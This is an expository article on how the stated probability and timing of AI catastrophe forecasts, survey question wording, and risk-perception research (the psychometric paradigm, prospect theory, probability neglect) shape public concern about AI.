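# How the framing of timing and probability shapes public concern about AI catastrophe

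## What a forecast of AI catastrophe states, and how public concern is measured

Some researchers and AI company leaders believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill most or all of humanity, or permanently take control of the future from humans. Since 2023, many of them have said so publicly, usually in a forecast with a probability, a date or both. Psychologists and political scientists call the choice of how to present an issue "framing", and they study it because it can change what an audience thinks. For AI catastrophe, the questions are whether a high probability alarms people more than a low one, whether a date of 2030 alarms them more than 2060, and how much of any difference comes from the wording.

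An AI catastrophe is an outcome of advanced AI as bad as mass death, human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, stresses that this figure is subjective and that there is no standard method for estimating it. Because there are no past cases to count, people base their estimates on how soon they think powerful AI will come, how hard it is to make safe and how well governments will cope.

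### An event, a window and a condition

A probability of AI catastrophe means little unless one knows how catastrophe is defined. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a far lower threshold. It reports a Delphi study, a survey that the same experts answer over several rounds, in which 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses could count as catastrophic. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of reaching that threshold by 2030. Without the definition, this looks like a forecast of the end of the world within five years, even though a large enough financial loss would meet the threshold.

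Even small changes in how the event is described can affect the forecast. In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. Another random group estimated how likely human *inability to control* AI is to cause the same outcomes, and their median was 10%. This is odd because any catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. In the next round, the median for the first question was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

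The forecast window is the period a probability refers to, and it is easily left out. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his estimate correctly in the body, but the headline gives no window and the summary at the top uses "this decade", which leaves a little over four years at most. In the same article, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warns about the end of the decade, so an editor may have combined the two time frames.

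A forecast may also be conditional on advanced AI existing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will exist by 2060, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Her conditional probability of catastrophe is 20% and her unconditional one is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, and she could honestly give either as her p(doom). Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), argues for dropping the term because of this sort of ambiguity. He points out that some people mean death by AI within five to ten years, others within 80 to 200 years, and others soon after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of a human mind).

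A forecast can also be conditional on what people do about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of AI extinction for two decades, argues in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that a useful probability of doom depends on the action taken. The Delphi study's results support his point. The number of risks above the 10% mark fell from 18 to five when its experts assumed pragmatic mitigations instead of business as usual.

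Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, has given several probabilities that could each be reported in a headline as his p(doom). In 2023 he put 22% on an AI takeover, 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same period. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", a forecast that names an event but gives no percentage or date.

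### What a longer window does to the number

A person might believe that, each year until a catastrophe happens, AI has a 1% chance of causing one. On that view, the chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 0.99, through two years 0.99 × 0.99, and through n years 0.99ⁿ. The probability of a catastrophe within n years is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Forecast window, starting in 2026 | Probability of catastrophe |
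|---|---|
| One year | 1% |
| Ten years | 9.6% |
| Fifty years | 39.5% |
| Until 2100 (74 years) | 52.5% |
| One hundred years | 63.4% |

All five rows describe the same belief, so a newspaper could accurately report her forecast as either "1% risk this year" or "AI catastrophe more likely than not this century".

Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year, or 4.1% over four years. A 10% risk over four years would require 2.6% a year. So the slip from "the next decade" to "this decade" multiplies the implied yearly risk by about two and a half, even though the stated probability is still 10%.

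A constant rate is probably a poor simplification for AI. Christiano's ten-year period starts when powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects such a period soon, and thinks it holds nearly all the danger, will give almost the same probability for the next fifty years as for the next hundred. That may be why Grace and colleagues found so little effect when they added "within the next 100 years" to their question for a third random group. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% when the question gave no time window. Respondents may instead have paid little attention to the added words, and their answers can't show which explanation is right.

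### Asking for a probability or asking for a year

Researchers can ask forecasters about timing in two ways. In a fixed-date question, they name a year and ask how likely the event is by then. In a fixed-probability question, they name a probability and ask for the year by which the event will be that likely. The answers should be consistent, so someone who thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 should answer "50%" when asked about 2050 and "2050" when asked about 50%.

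People's forecasts depend on whether they are asked for probabilities or dates. Grace and colleagues asked respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and the other half gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers. The forecast probability reached 50% in 34 years (about 2057) for the group given fixed dates and in 17 years (about 2040) for the group given fixed probabilities. Weighting the two groups equally gave a combined forecast of 2047.

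The same gap had appeared in earlier rounds, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate. Their result concerns when a capability will arrive, so it doesn't directly address catastrophe or alarm. But it means that any date in an expert forecast depends partly on how the question is asked.

### Four measures of concern

Researchers who study public concern about AI catastrophe measure at least four things: the probability people assign to it, how much they worry about it, the priority they want society to give it, and their support for particular policies.

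A bus driver filling in a questionnaire might put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. On a scale from 1 to 5, she rates her worry at 2 because she rarely thinks about it. She rates her agreement that governments should treat the problem as a priority at 4, because she considers 10% high for something so bad. She rates her support for a law to halt the training of larger AI models at 2, because she expects other countries to carry on regardless. She then reads that the danger may come by 2035, when her children will be in their twenties. Her worry rises to 4 and her support for the law to 3, but her probability estimate and priority rating stay the same.

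Whether the article has made her more concerned depends on what a researcher asks. One who asked only about probability would report no effect, while one who asked only about worry would report a large effect. Both would be right, and her answers are consistent, because the questions measure different things. Worry is a feeling, and it may depend less on the odds than on dread risk, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Priority is how she ranks the risk against other problems. Her support for a law also depends on what she thinks of the law.

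Real respondents diverge too. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the audience of a book talk at Harvard. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people in their main analysis put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or higher, but 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At least 36% of the audience, then, wanted it to be a priority while giving a probability below 40%. (The question told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which may have pushed their probabilities up.)

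Some surveys do not separate likelihood from severity. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserves, but they could not tell whether "extreme concern" meant that a scenario was likely, disastrous or both.

### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment is a survey that randomly assigns respondents different texts or questions. Suppose 1,000 people take part. Half read a warning of AI catastrophe by 2035, half read the same warning with the date changed to 2075, and everyone then answers the same question about worry. Because the assignment is random, the two halves should contain about as many engineers, pessimists and other kinds of people. If their average worry differs by more than chance would explain, the change of date caused the difference.

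Researchers who only compare one warning with another can't tell whether either raised worry. They also need a control group that reads nothing or reads about something unrelated.

Kestin and Soares had no control group. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at the Harvard event that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. The audience's mean probability estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after. The arguments may well have caused the rise, but the same people had answered the same questions about an hour earlier and were sitting in front of a speaker whose view they knew. Kestin and Soares themselves raise the possibility of social pressure. Sending a random half of the ticket-holders to a lecture on another subject would have shown how much answers change without the arguments. Even then,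 the experiment would have tested the hour of talk as a whole and could not have separated the effects of its probabilities, dates and scenarios.

On a five-point scale, a small shift in the average can come from a minority of people changing their answers while most do not. For example, the audience's average confidence in its own estimates rose by 0.30, from 2.72 to 3.02, because 31 people moved up, seven moved down and 51 stayed where they were.

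Researchers often compare results across scales using d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If answers on worry have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a 0.3-point difference between the groups gives a d of 0.25. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

A null result is a difference too small to distinguish from chance. How much it proves depends mostly on the number of respondents. Grace and colleagues tested two definitions of AI safety research on 1,329 people. One definition included an extra example about bias, and the groups differed by a d of −0.03 in how much priority they wanted the research to have. If the two groups were about equal in size, the plausible range for the true effect runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.08, so the extra example made next to no difference.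 With 100 people, the range would have been about 0.4 either side of the estimate. An experiment that small would miss a true effect of 0.25 about three times in four, so a null result from it would be very weak evidence that there was no effect.

Large experiments can also miss effects. If 93% of an audience agrees beforehand, agreement can barely rise. Respondents may skim the text or may have heard its claims before. Opposite reactions can also cancel out. At Harvard, 60% of the people who knew only a little about the subject raised their probability and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it, though two people are thin evidence for anything about experts. The warning may also have changed one of the other three measures.

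### The same facts or different ones

Framing in the strict sense means presenting the same facts in different words. Researchers call this equivalence framing. Its forms, according to *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, include giving a quantity per day rather than per year, or a rate per 100 people rather than per 10,000. Much of what people loosely call framing instead gives two audiences different information, so we would expect their reactions to differ.

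A difference in concern between two versions of a forecast can have different explanations. Someone who fears "1 in 10" more than "10%" is reacting to the wording, since both state the same probability. But someone who fears a catastrophe in 2030 more than one in 2060 may be reasoning well, because the nearer date leaves less time to prepare and she is more likely to be alive for it.

| Comparison | What differs |
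|---|---|
| 10% against 1 in 10 | Wording only |
| "By 2036" against "within ten years", read in 2026 | Wording only |
| Fixed-date against fixed-probability question | Wording only, on the respondent's side |
| 1% a year against 9.6% over ten years | Wording only, if the yearly risk is constant |
| 5% against 20% | Information |
| A forecast of 2026 against one of 2060 | Information |
| 10% against "somewhere between 1% and 20%" | Information |
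| Extinction against the death of a tenth of humanity, or against job loss | Information |
| A warning before its date against the same warning after the date has passed | Information |

It can be hard to tell whether two forecasts differ only because of wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines will be able to take over all tasks, and others when machines will be able to take over all *occupations*. One would expect nearly the same answer, but the even-odds date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the next round, Portfolio reports, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the people who answered about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may also have pictured physical work in one case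 and not in the other. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

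## Dread and the unknown: the qualities that make a hazard alarming

People do not fear technologies in proportion to the deaths they cause. Car crashes kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power, but nuclear power often feels more dangerous. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tried to explain such differences by asking people about the qualities of each hazard, such as whether its victims choose to take the risk and whether it kills them one at a time. Psychologists call this method the psychometric paradigm, and many still start from it when they study why some hazards alarm people more than others.

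### From ratings to dimensions

Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to assess 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. One group judged how much each item benefits society, and a second group judged the risk of dying from it. The second group gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to become. Finally, they rated every item for nine qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online and changed as little as they could.

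The researchers average everyone's ratings into a table with a row for each of the 30 hazards and a column for each of the nine qualities. Many of the columns overlap. In 2013, for example, the hazards that people rated as new were mostly the ones they thought victims knew little about (the correlation was 0.86). The researchers therefore use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that can summarize all nine columns. Each quality gets a loading on each factor, which works like a correlation. A loading near 1 or −1 means the quality and the factor are closely related, and a loading near 0 means they are unrelated.

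| Quality | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed in effect | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
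| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the 1978 ratings and 84% in 2013. Researchers now call them dread risk and unknown risk. Unknown risk is the sense that a hazard is new, unobservable, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. The factors did not separate cleanly in 1978, when the rating for dread loaded slightly more on unknown risk than on dread risk. Later studies by the same group found a cleaner division, which the 2013 results resemble. Both samples are too small to show how much really changed between 1978 and 2013.

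### Timing, scale and probability in the ratings

The scale for delay measures the gap between exposure and harm. In the 2013 data, it loads heavily on unknown risk and hardly at all on dread. X-rays and smoking scored 5.7 and 5.5 out of 7, because cancer takes years to appear, while handguns scored 1.8. A forecast of AI catastrophe in 2060 differs because the event is decades away but might kill people at once when it comes. None of the nine scales measures when an event is expected or how remote it feels, which psychologists call psychological distance.

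The size of the harm is measured more directly. Respondents rated whether each hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, and hazards rated as catastrophic also tend to be dreaded. But commercial aviation scored 6.0 and nuclear power just under that, so an airliner crash is already near the top of the range. This leaves almost no room to distinguish it from the death of a tenth of humanity, let alone extinction.

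None of the scales measures how likely a mishap is. The closest is the severity scale, on which people rate how likely the consequences are to be fatal if a mishap happens. For AI, the equivalent would be rating how likely humanity is to die out if it loses control of AI, without rating how likely it is to lose control. The separate question about overall risk does mention the risk of dying, but each person decides how much to think about odds when answering it. So the paradigm can't show whether people react to how bad an outcome is with little regard for its likelihood (probability neglect). It is also no evidence that a stated probability leaves people unmoved, because nobody in these studies reads one.

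### What perceived risk follows

Slovic (1987) concluded in *Perception of risk* that how risky lay people think a technology is, and how strictly they want governments to regulate it, depend more on dread than on the number of deaths experts expect from it. This is the paradigm's best-known conclusion.

The 2013 replication supports about half of this. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the two factors together explained 60% of the differences in average perceived risk among the 30 hazards, and that more dreaded hazards seemed riskier. Nuclear power had the second-highest perceived risk, at 64, behind handguns at 77 and ahead of motor vehicles at 50. The ranking of the hazards had barely changed in 35 years.

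The more unknown a hazard was, the less risky people thought it, and this effect was about as large as that of dread. In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but people still placed it near the top for overall risk.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's data don't show that mystery reassures people about AI, because their 30 hazards are mostly familiar ones. Food colouring got the highest score for being unknown to science, but that was only 3.2 out of 7, so the list can't show how people react to a badly understood hazard. The individual scales also give odd results when all nine are entered together: newer hazards seem riskier, but so do more controllable ones, and neither dread nor severity has a detectable effect of its own. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, small changes in the data could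 easily alter these results.

The replication differs most from the original in how perceived risk relates to the wish for more safety. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the hazards they thought riskier, with correlations of about 0.7. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average people judged their present risk about acceptable. Motor vehicles scored lower for risk, but the people who had rated risks wanted them nearly eight times safer. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous might likewise oppose a law against it because she values what it does for her.

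### AI as one entry among 1,004

The description of an AI catastrophe includes nearly every quality on the list. It would kill or disempower enormous numbers of people, most of them would have had no say in it, and by the time it happened they could do little to protect themselves. It is also new, and scientists disagree about how it would happen. This description puts it in the same corner of the map as nuclear power in 1978, but people asked about "AI" may not be thinking of a catastrophe.

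The largest set of psychometric ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI, which is listed only by that name. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) assembled the norms in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe each source is, on a scale from −100 to 100, and another group of 2,360 rated the same sources on nine qualities close to the original ones. Each person in the first group rated 100 sources, and each person in the second rated 20.

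Their article discusses the sources as a group and does not examine AI's position or compare it with nuclear energy's. Any such comparison would be dated, because data collection ended on 10 October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT launched. Respondents saw only a word or two for each source, so "artificial intelligence" might have made one person think of a film and another of a spam filter.

The norms test the two-dimensional map on a far larger list, and it holds up less well there. Hussain and colleagues found one strong component, made up largely of the qualities associated with dread, that correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. They found no clear second component for the unknown. Whether a hazard is new and whether the people exposed know about it were tied to the dread component at least as closely as to the second one, which mattered little more than the third, fourth or fifth.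 They conclude that dividing perceived risk into dread and the unknown may be too simple.

Together, the nine qualities still accounted for 82% of the differences in average perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues raised the figure to 91% by adding information from a separate project in which people say the first words that come to mind when they hear a cue word. Much of what the nine scales did not capture concerned the emotions a word arouses and how common or familiar the word is. So a hazard's name may itself cause some of the alarm, before anyone thinks about the hazard's qualities.

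### Seventy-one things AI might do

Describing AI catastrophe to people is a better way to find out what they think about it. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, ranging from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany, to each rate 15 statements picked at random.

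Participants rated how likely each statement was to come true within ten years, how much risk it posed to them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative. The researchers dropped a question about risk to society because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk. Brauner and colleagues call this a use of the psychometric model, but they did not ask about dread, control, newness or delay, so their ratings can't place AI on the older map. The ratings do include likelihood, which that map leaves out.

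The scores in the table are ratings from −100 to 100, not probabilities. The public's −20 for the likelihood that AI destroys humanity corresponds to an average of about 3 on the respondents' six-point scale, and the experts' −76 corresponds to about 1.6.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
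| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −43 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | −22 | 40 | 18 | −44 | −48 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 | −34 | 3 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 25 | 55 | 58 | 56 | −46 | −22 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 | −66 | −92 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 61 |

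The public saw more personal risk in AI deciding whom to hire than in AI destroying humanity. That could be sensible, since they also thought AI hiring was more likely. It is much harder to explain why, when asked to assume each event would happen, they judged the destruction of humanity to be about as negative as personal loneliness. Experts rated the two very differently, although only about 25 of them rated each statement.

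I would be surprised if many Germans really thought the two equally bad. <br>

Brauner and colleagues say that such brief statements capture quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements, and some respondents may not have taken the destruction of humanity seriously enough to use the end of the scale.

Brauner and colleagues used each person's average ratings of risk and benefit to predict their average rating of overall value. Among the public, a 10-point rise in perceived risk went with a 3.6-point fall in value, and a 10-point rise in perceived benefit went with a 7-point increase. Together, risk and benefit explained 82% of the differences between people in their value ratings. Among experts, a 10-point rise in perceived risk went with only a 2-point fall in value, and the two ratings explained 55% of the differences.

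These models leave out likelihood, but the published correlations are enough to calculate what it would add. It would add less than a tenth of a percentage point for the public and about four points for the experts. The wording of the question encouraged the public's apparent indifference to probability, because someone who has just assumed that an event happens has no reason to consider how likely it was.

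Perceived risk is a fairer test, because "risk" ordinarily includes the chance of harm. Members of the public who thought the statements more likely to come true also saw somewhat more risk in them, with a correlation of 0.21. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between likelihood and risk was 0.15, which could be due to chance. This test is still weak evidence about harmful events, because the list also includes welcome ones. AI that improves people's health, for example, does not become riskier by being more likely. Among the plainly harmful statements, likelihood and risk often went together. Criminal misuse scored highest of all 71 for risk and second highest for likelihood, while threats to the respondent's own career and private life scored low on both. An exception was AI that "decides about our death", which scored low for likelihood but fairly high for risk.

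The public's average risk scores ranged from −23 for AI being humorous to 68 for criminal misuse. "AI" therefore covers many hazards, and when a survey asks only how risky AI is, each respondent chooses which hazard to rate. If average concern about AI rises from one year to the next, people may be more afraid of extinction, or they may have started thinking about their jobs.

### Sjöberg's objection

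Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, has long argued that the paradigm explains much less than its supporters believe. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he estimated that it explains only around 20% of the variance in individual people's answers before they are averaged. He proposed adding another factor, whether a hazard seems unnatural.

Averaging ratings across people can turn a weak relationship into a strong one. Suppose risk ratings vary partly because hazards have different reputations (a variance of 1) and partly because each person has their own quirks (a variance of 4). If dread captures the reputations perfectly, it explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 100 people cancels out most of the quirks, reducing their variance to 4/100, or 0.04. Dread then explains 1/1.04, or about 96%, of the variation in the average ratings.

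The 60% in the 2013 replication and the 82% in the Basel norms both come from averages. Individual people agree much less than you would expect from these figures. Agreement among the 2013 respondents was 0.37 for perceived risk and 0.28 for dread, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, accept that averaging inflates the relationships, but point out that most studies of unaveraged data also changed the question. The original researchers asked why people find nuclear power riskier than bicycles, while many later ones asked why one person finds nuclear power riskier than her neighbour does. Dread might explain differences between hazards well but differences between people badly, so a low figure could come from the change of question as well as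 from the lack of averaging. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) adds to this defence by reporting that the usual factors explain more about individual participants than previously thought.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Averages help predict which hazards will worry a country, but a campaigner who wants to know how a particular reader will respond to a warning about AI should expect something closer to Sjöberg's 20%.

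Sjöberg also argued, in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), that novelty carries little weight in perceived risk and that experts see risks much as the public does, except for the risks they are responsible for managing, which they judge to be far smaller. Brauner and colleagues suggest that the AI researchers in the German study saw less risk than the public because familiarity with AI reassures them. Another possible reason, given Sjöberg's argument, is that the researchers were rating their own field.

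### Whether a change of message would change alarm

All of these results are correlations. A person may fear a hazard because it seems uncontrollable, or may fear it first and then, when a researcher asks, agree that it is uncontrollable, fatal and dreadful. The dread rating is especially open to this second possibility because it measures a gut reaction that is close to alarm itself, so its correlation with alarm is not very informative.

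A general liking or dislike of AI could also produce the pattern. In the German study, people who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit in it, with a correlation of −0.64. Yet a powerful AI system could be both very useful and very dangerous. Brauner and colleagues suspect that people adjust the two ratings to fit each other. If an overall feeling about AI shapes every answer, a message that changes how people see one quality might not change that feeling, and so might not change their alarm.

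Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, questioned the assumption that qualities such as dread belong to the hazard itself. If these qualities depend partly on the person, the same sentence about AI could make one reader feel helpless while another sees a problem for engineers to solve.

A survey experiment could settle some of this by comparing responses to two warnings, one saying that operators can shut the AI system down and the other saying that they can't. Reading that shutdown is possible might also make catastrophe seem less likely, so the researchers would need to ask respondents how likely they think catastrophe is as well as how much it worries them.

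## Stated probabilities: the size of the number and the form it takes

Several theories in psychology imply that concern does not rise in proportion to probability, so someone whose p(doom) rose from 5% to 20% would not become four times as concerned. Psychologists have mostly tested these theories on gambles and electric shocks. The few studies about AI mostly examine the probabilities people give, which depend heavily on how researchers ask for them.

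### How much weight a probability carries

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between risky options, quantifies the shortfall. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose repeatedly between a gamble and a sure amount of money. A student might choose between losing $10 for certain and a 5% chance of losing $100. The researchers varied the sure amount to find the point at which the two options seemed equally bad.

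The median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 25% chance as bad as losing $23.50. The average losses from these gambles are $5 and $25. So the students overreacted to the smaller probability, and making the loss five times as likely made the gamble seem only about three times as bad.

Tversky and Kahneman summarized such choices by giving each probability p a decision weight, w(p), which measures how much it counts when someone makes a choice. For losses, the formula is:

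w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The number g controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If g is 1, every weight equals its probability. The median student's g for losses was 0.69.

Calculating the weight of a 5% probability starts with raising 0.05 and 0.95 to the power of 0.69, which gives 0.127 and 0.965. Their sum is 1.092, and raising that to the power of 1/0.69 gives 1.136. Dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives a weight of about 0.11. The same steps give a 20% probability a weight of 0.329 divided by 1.282, or about 0.26.

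| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.111 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 0.257 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.454 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.775 | 0.9 |

A 20% probability therefore carries about 2.3 times the weight of a 5% probability, although it is four times as large. The first five percentage points add 0.111 to the weight, and the next fifteen add only 0.146.

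These weights are an unreliable guide to concern about AI catastrophe. The largest loss in the experiment was $400, and Tversky and Kahneman say that the usual aversion to small chances of loss holds only if the outcomes are not extreme. They describe the formula as a good approximation between 5% and 95%, a range that excludes many people's p(doom). The weights also come from choices about money, so they reflect what people would give up to avoid a risk more than how much it worries them.

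The students also had no reason to doubt the odds they were given in the experiment, whereas a p(doom) is someone's opinion. A reader who hears a researcher say 20% might raise her own estimate from 2% to 4%, or not change it. The formula applies to her resulting estimate, so the effect of a headline depends on how much she trusts the number as well as how she weighs it.

### Fear and probability

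In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue that people judge how likely and how bad a risk is, but also feel something about it, such as fear or dread. When the judgment and the feeling conflict, the feeling often has more influence on what people do.

Loewenstein and colleagues think fear comes largely from a mental picture of the outcome. Someone who imagines winning the lottery pictures much the same thing whether her chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The same should be true of imagining the end of humanity. If so, fear should jump when a catastrophe goes from impossible to possible and change much less as the probability rises further.

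In some experiments, researchers tell people how strong an electric shock will be and how likely they are to receive it, then count down while recording their heart rate and sweating. People show more arousal when they expect a stronger shock, but the stated probability makes no difference unless it is zero.

They also cite a study that asked people how much they would pay for risky investments and how much they would worry while waiting for the result. The prices depended on the probabilities, but the probabilities had no detectable effect on worry. This is weaker evidence, because a statistically significant effect and a nonsignificant one may be about the same size.

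Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the shape of the weighting function itself depends on feeling. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, they argue, people are more sensitive to the difference between impossible and barely possible, and less sensitive to differences in the middle of the range. They asked participants how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful electric shock. Loewenstein and colleagues report the results:

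| Probability of the bad outcome | Payment to avoid losing $20 | Payment to avoid a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The payment to avoid losing money rose eighteenfold, while the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If people treat AI catastrophe like the shock, even a rise in its stated probability from 1% to 99% would lead them to pay only about 1.4 times as much, and a rise from 5% to 20% would presumably have a smaller effect.

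*A shocking experiment* (2007) casts doubt on this. Participants chose between lotteries whose outcomes were real electric shocks, and their probability weights were similar to those from earlier studies of money losses. The paper concluded that people weigh probabilities in much the same way whatever the unpleasant outcome is.

The results may disagree because the tasks differed. People choosing between two lotteries can compare their probabilities, while people putting a dollar price on a shock must decide how bad it is and may give little further thought to its probability. Readers usually meet a p(doom) in one article at a time, with no second figure to compare it with, which is closer to the pricing task. This would make Rottenstreich and Hsee's result the better guide to how readers react, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

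The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when people feel strong emotions about a hazard, they focus on the bad outcome and pay too little attention to how likely it is. They may then demand laws against a very improbable danger.

In his account of probability neglect, Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often affect people, but much less than standard theories of rational choice predict. He expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would have to give up to avoid the risk. He adds that people who neglect probability may treat a real risk as if it did not exist. For example, someone who finds the idea of AI killing everyone silly might dismiss a 20% chance of it as readily as a 5% chance.

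The accounts make different predictions about someone whose p(doom) rises from 5% to 20%:

| Account | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Concern proportional to probability | Four times as much concern |
| Tversky and Kahneman | About 2.3 times the weight in a decision |
| Rottenstreich and Hsee | At most about 1.4 times the willingness to pay, if catastrophe is like a shock |
| Loewenstein and colleagues | Little extra fear, though she may judge the risk to be higher |
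| Sunstein | More demand for action, but well short of four times as much |

Some of these could be true together because they concern different measures. For example, her fear might hardly change while she ranks AI several places higher among her political priorities.

A flat response can also reflect a threshold rather than neglect. Suppose a respondent thinks the government should require outside testing of powerful AI systems if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. She will support the requirement equally at 5% and at 20% because both are above her threshold, just as she would refuse to board an aeroplane with either chance of crashing. Equal worry or equal willingness to pay at both probabilities would be harder to explain this way.

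People put extra value on eliminating a risk entirely, and this may matter more for policy than the size of the stated probability. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of an insect spray that could poison people who used it. Consumers would pay considerably more to cut the risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the second change prevents twice as many poisonings. On Tversky and Kahneman's formula, removing a 5% chance of catastrophe lowers its decision weight by 0.111, while cutting the chance from 20% to 15% lowers it by only 0.040. A campaigner who promised to make AI safe might therefore win more support than one who promised to make it safer, even if both expected to reduce the risk by five percentage points.

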